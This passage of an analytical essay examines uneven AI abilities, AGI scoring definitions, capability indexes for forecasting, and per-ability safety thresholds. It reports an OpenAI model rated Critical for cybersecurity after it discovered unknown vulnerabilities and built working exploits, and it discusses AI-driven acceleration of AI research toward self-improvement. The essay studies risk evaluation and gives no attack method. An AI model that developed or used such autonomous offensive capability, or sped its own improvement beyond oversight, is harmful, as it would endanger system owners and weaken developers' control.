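Other well-known gaps may have closed without anyone rechecking them. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best model in a test read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, although an AI system had already reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The clock result predates the current models, so it is weaker evidence of unevenness in them than in earlier models.

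New gaps keep appearing partly because of how researchers choose tests. A benchmark on which every model scores 99% can't distinguish between models, so researchers replace it with one that current models fail. If they do this every year, the benchmarks in use will always show large weaknesses, even if models are catching up with people on every task. To find out whether abilities are becoming more even, researchers would have to keep testing models on the same varied set of tasks, including those that have become easy.

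They would also have to decide how to measure a gap. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The gap between the shorter and longer tasks grew slightly in percentage points, from 10 to 11, but it shrank as a ratio, because the success rate on the longer tasks rose from 57% to 76% of the rate on the shorter ones. Infobae also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would affect both figures.

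The evidence is consistent with gaps closing quickly where a program can check success and more slowly where a person must judge the result. Training on checkable answers would produce that pattern. Measurement may exaggerate it, though, since nobody has a reliable scale for taste, so steady progress there would be easy to miss. Mollick doesn't treat the remaining weaknesses as permanent. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, quotes him as wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long this phase will last.

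### What a score for AGI hides

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines "human-level" with a percentage score. The score covers ten equally weighted domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and a system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten would score 100%.

The definition has an advantage over most indexes because each domain can contribute at most 10% of the score. A model that is far better than any person at mathematics gets no extra credit, so its skill there cannot make up for having no memory. A score of 100% therefore gives the full profile, since it requires full marks in every domain.

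Below 100%, the score quickly becomes less informative. If a system's total is *a*%, its weakest domain could be as low as

100 − 10 × (100 − *a*)%,

or zero if that is negative. This happens when the other nine domains are complete and one domain accounts for everything missing.

| Total score | Lowest possible level in the weakest domain |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 90% or less | 0% |

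A system that scores 90% could be slightly below human level in every domain, or it could have full marks in nine domains and be unable to remember anything new. These two systems would suit very different work. An office could use the first as a slightly weak employee, but someone might have to brief the second again every morning.

Morris and colleagues prefer to define levels of AGI by a floor, the level a system reaches across all abilities. A floor reflects any missing ability but doesn't show how far the other abilities exceed the weakest one. Suppose, with invented dates, that a model reaches human level at nine abilities in 2025 and at the tenth in 2032. For seven years its floor is below human level, although it may be superhuman at most of the nine. When the floor reaches human level, the model will be far beyond people in almost everything else. On this definition, AI would have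 many of its effects long before it counted as "human-level".

AI's effects on employment also depend on its profile of abilities. The economist Alex Imas told The Indian Express that most jobs involve several tasks, and that if AI automates only some of them, workers may have time for more important work. Morris and colleagues suggest that jagged systems are more likely to complement human workers, while smoother systems could quickly replace workers once the systems are cheap enough. This is a hypothesis, and even a jagged system could replace people in jobs that need only its strengths.

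Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who chairs the International AI Safety Report, goes further in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), saying that if AI remains jagged, it is meaningless to wait for a moment when it reaches human level. He adds that systems could be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways" and still be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that AI may already have dangerous capabilities. He therefore wants careful scientific tests of particular capabilities and risks.

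His argument is convincing against treating AGI as a single event that serves as a signal for governments to act, but it doesn't show that an overall score is meaningless. Children also become adults at different times in different respects, yet their age still predicts a lot about what they can do.

### Forecasting with one index

The strongest case for a single index is that it can measure how fast AI is improving. Models can go from near zero to the ceiling on an individual benchmark in less than a year, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. A benchmark that is useful for such a short time cannot show whether progress is faster this year than it was three years ago. The Epoch Capabilities Index can, because it links old and new models through the benchmarks they share.

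METR used Anthropic's version of that index when it studied the company's internal data between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also estimated that AI caused most of the acceleration. Such a change would be much harder to see in a list of separate benchmark results.

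The result has weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The comparison with OpenAI is less dramatic. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. Because the periods and models differ, the gap need not reflect an acceleration.

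Forecasts become much less certain when people convert the index into another measure, such as task length. One analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, started with an earlier model that could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. The rise in the index corresponded to 2.86 doublings of that length, which gives 12 × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours.

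Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI completing much shorter tasks. OpenAI's October figures support this. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeeded half the time was probably no more than a few hours, not 87. The figures concern different companies' models and different work, but those differences probably don't explain all of the more than twentyfold gap. Real assignments are also vaguer than benchmark tasks, and they fail for reasons that benchmarks leave out.

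Unevenness adds to the problem because the slowest part of a project limits how much the whole project can speed up. If AI makes half of a project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project still takes 55% of the original time, so the overall speed-up is only 1.8 times. An index that averages the two halves would show a much larger improvement. If the unchanged half then becomes ten times faster too, the overall speed-up jumps from 1.8 to 10 times, although the index may rise no more than it did before.

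An index can therefore be useful for forecasting its own future values and results on similar tests, but poor for forecasting when AI will do a particular job. Bengio's objection applies far more to forecasts about jobs than to forecasts of scores.

### Safety thresholds for separate abilities

AI companies use ability profiles when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the November models, assesses three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

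Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity as the ability to discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for the model it was developing, and it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, after the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them.

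An average would be a bad trigger for such decisions. Suppose an index gives equal weight to 20 tests, one of them in cybersecurity. A model that goes from 40% to 100% on that test gains only 3 points on the index, the same as a model that improves by 3 points on every test. Yet only the first may have become able to break into a bank's computers. Being weak at other tasks, such as designing websites, doesn't make a model that can write a working attack any less dangerous.

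Separate thresholds also lead to more useful precautions. Isolating a model from the internet makes sense if the danger is hacking, but it does little to stop a user from asking for help with a biological weapon. A company could learn from an overall score that a model is more capable than the last one, but not which precautions the model needs.

An overall index can still give warning when developers cannot set a threshold for a danger because they have not thought of it or do not know how to test for it. Abilities correlate so strongly across models that a sharp rise in the index is a reason to expect untested abilities to rise too. Morris and colleagues make a related argument about a model's weakest ability. Planning a complex attack takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a rise in the weakest ability may signal danger before any single ability looks extreme. They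 have not yet tested this, but it is plausible for attacks with many steps, where the weakest ability can ruin the plan.

An overall index is more useful for self-improvement than for any other danger, because the danger is that AI speeds up progress in general. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra says that, based on her reading of the policy and METR's report, Anthropic seems to have already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising a report on where the company stands in relation to the policy.

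The index does not capture the risks of specialised systems. R&D World describes a protein model with 111 million parameters that beat the previous leading methods on a standard benchmark, and a genetics model that outperformed one nearly 200 times its size. Neither could hold a conversation or write a program, so both would score close to zero on a general index. A developer who chose which systems to test for biological risks by their overall ability would never test these two.
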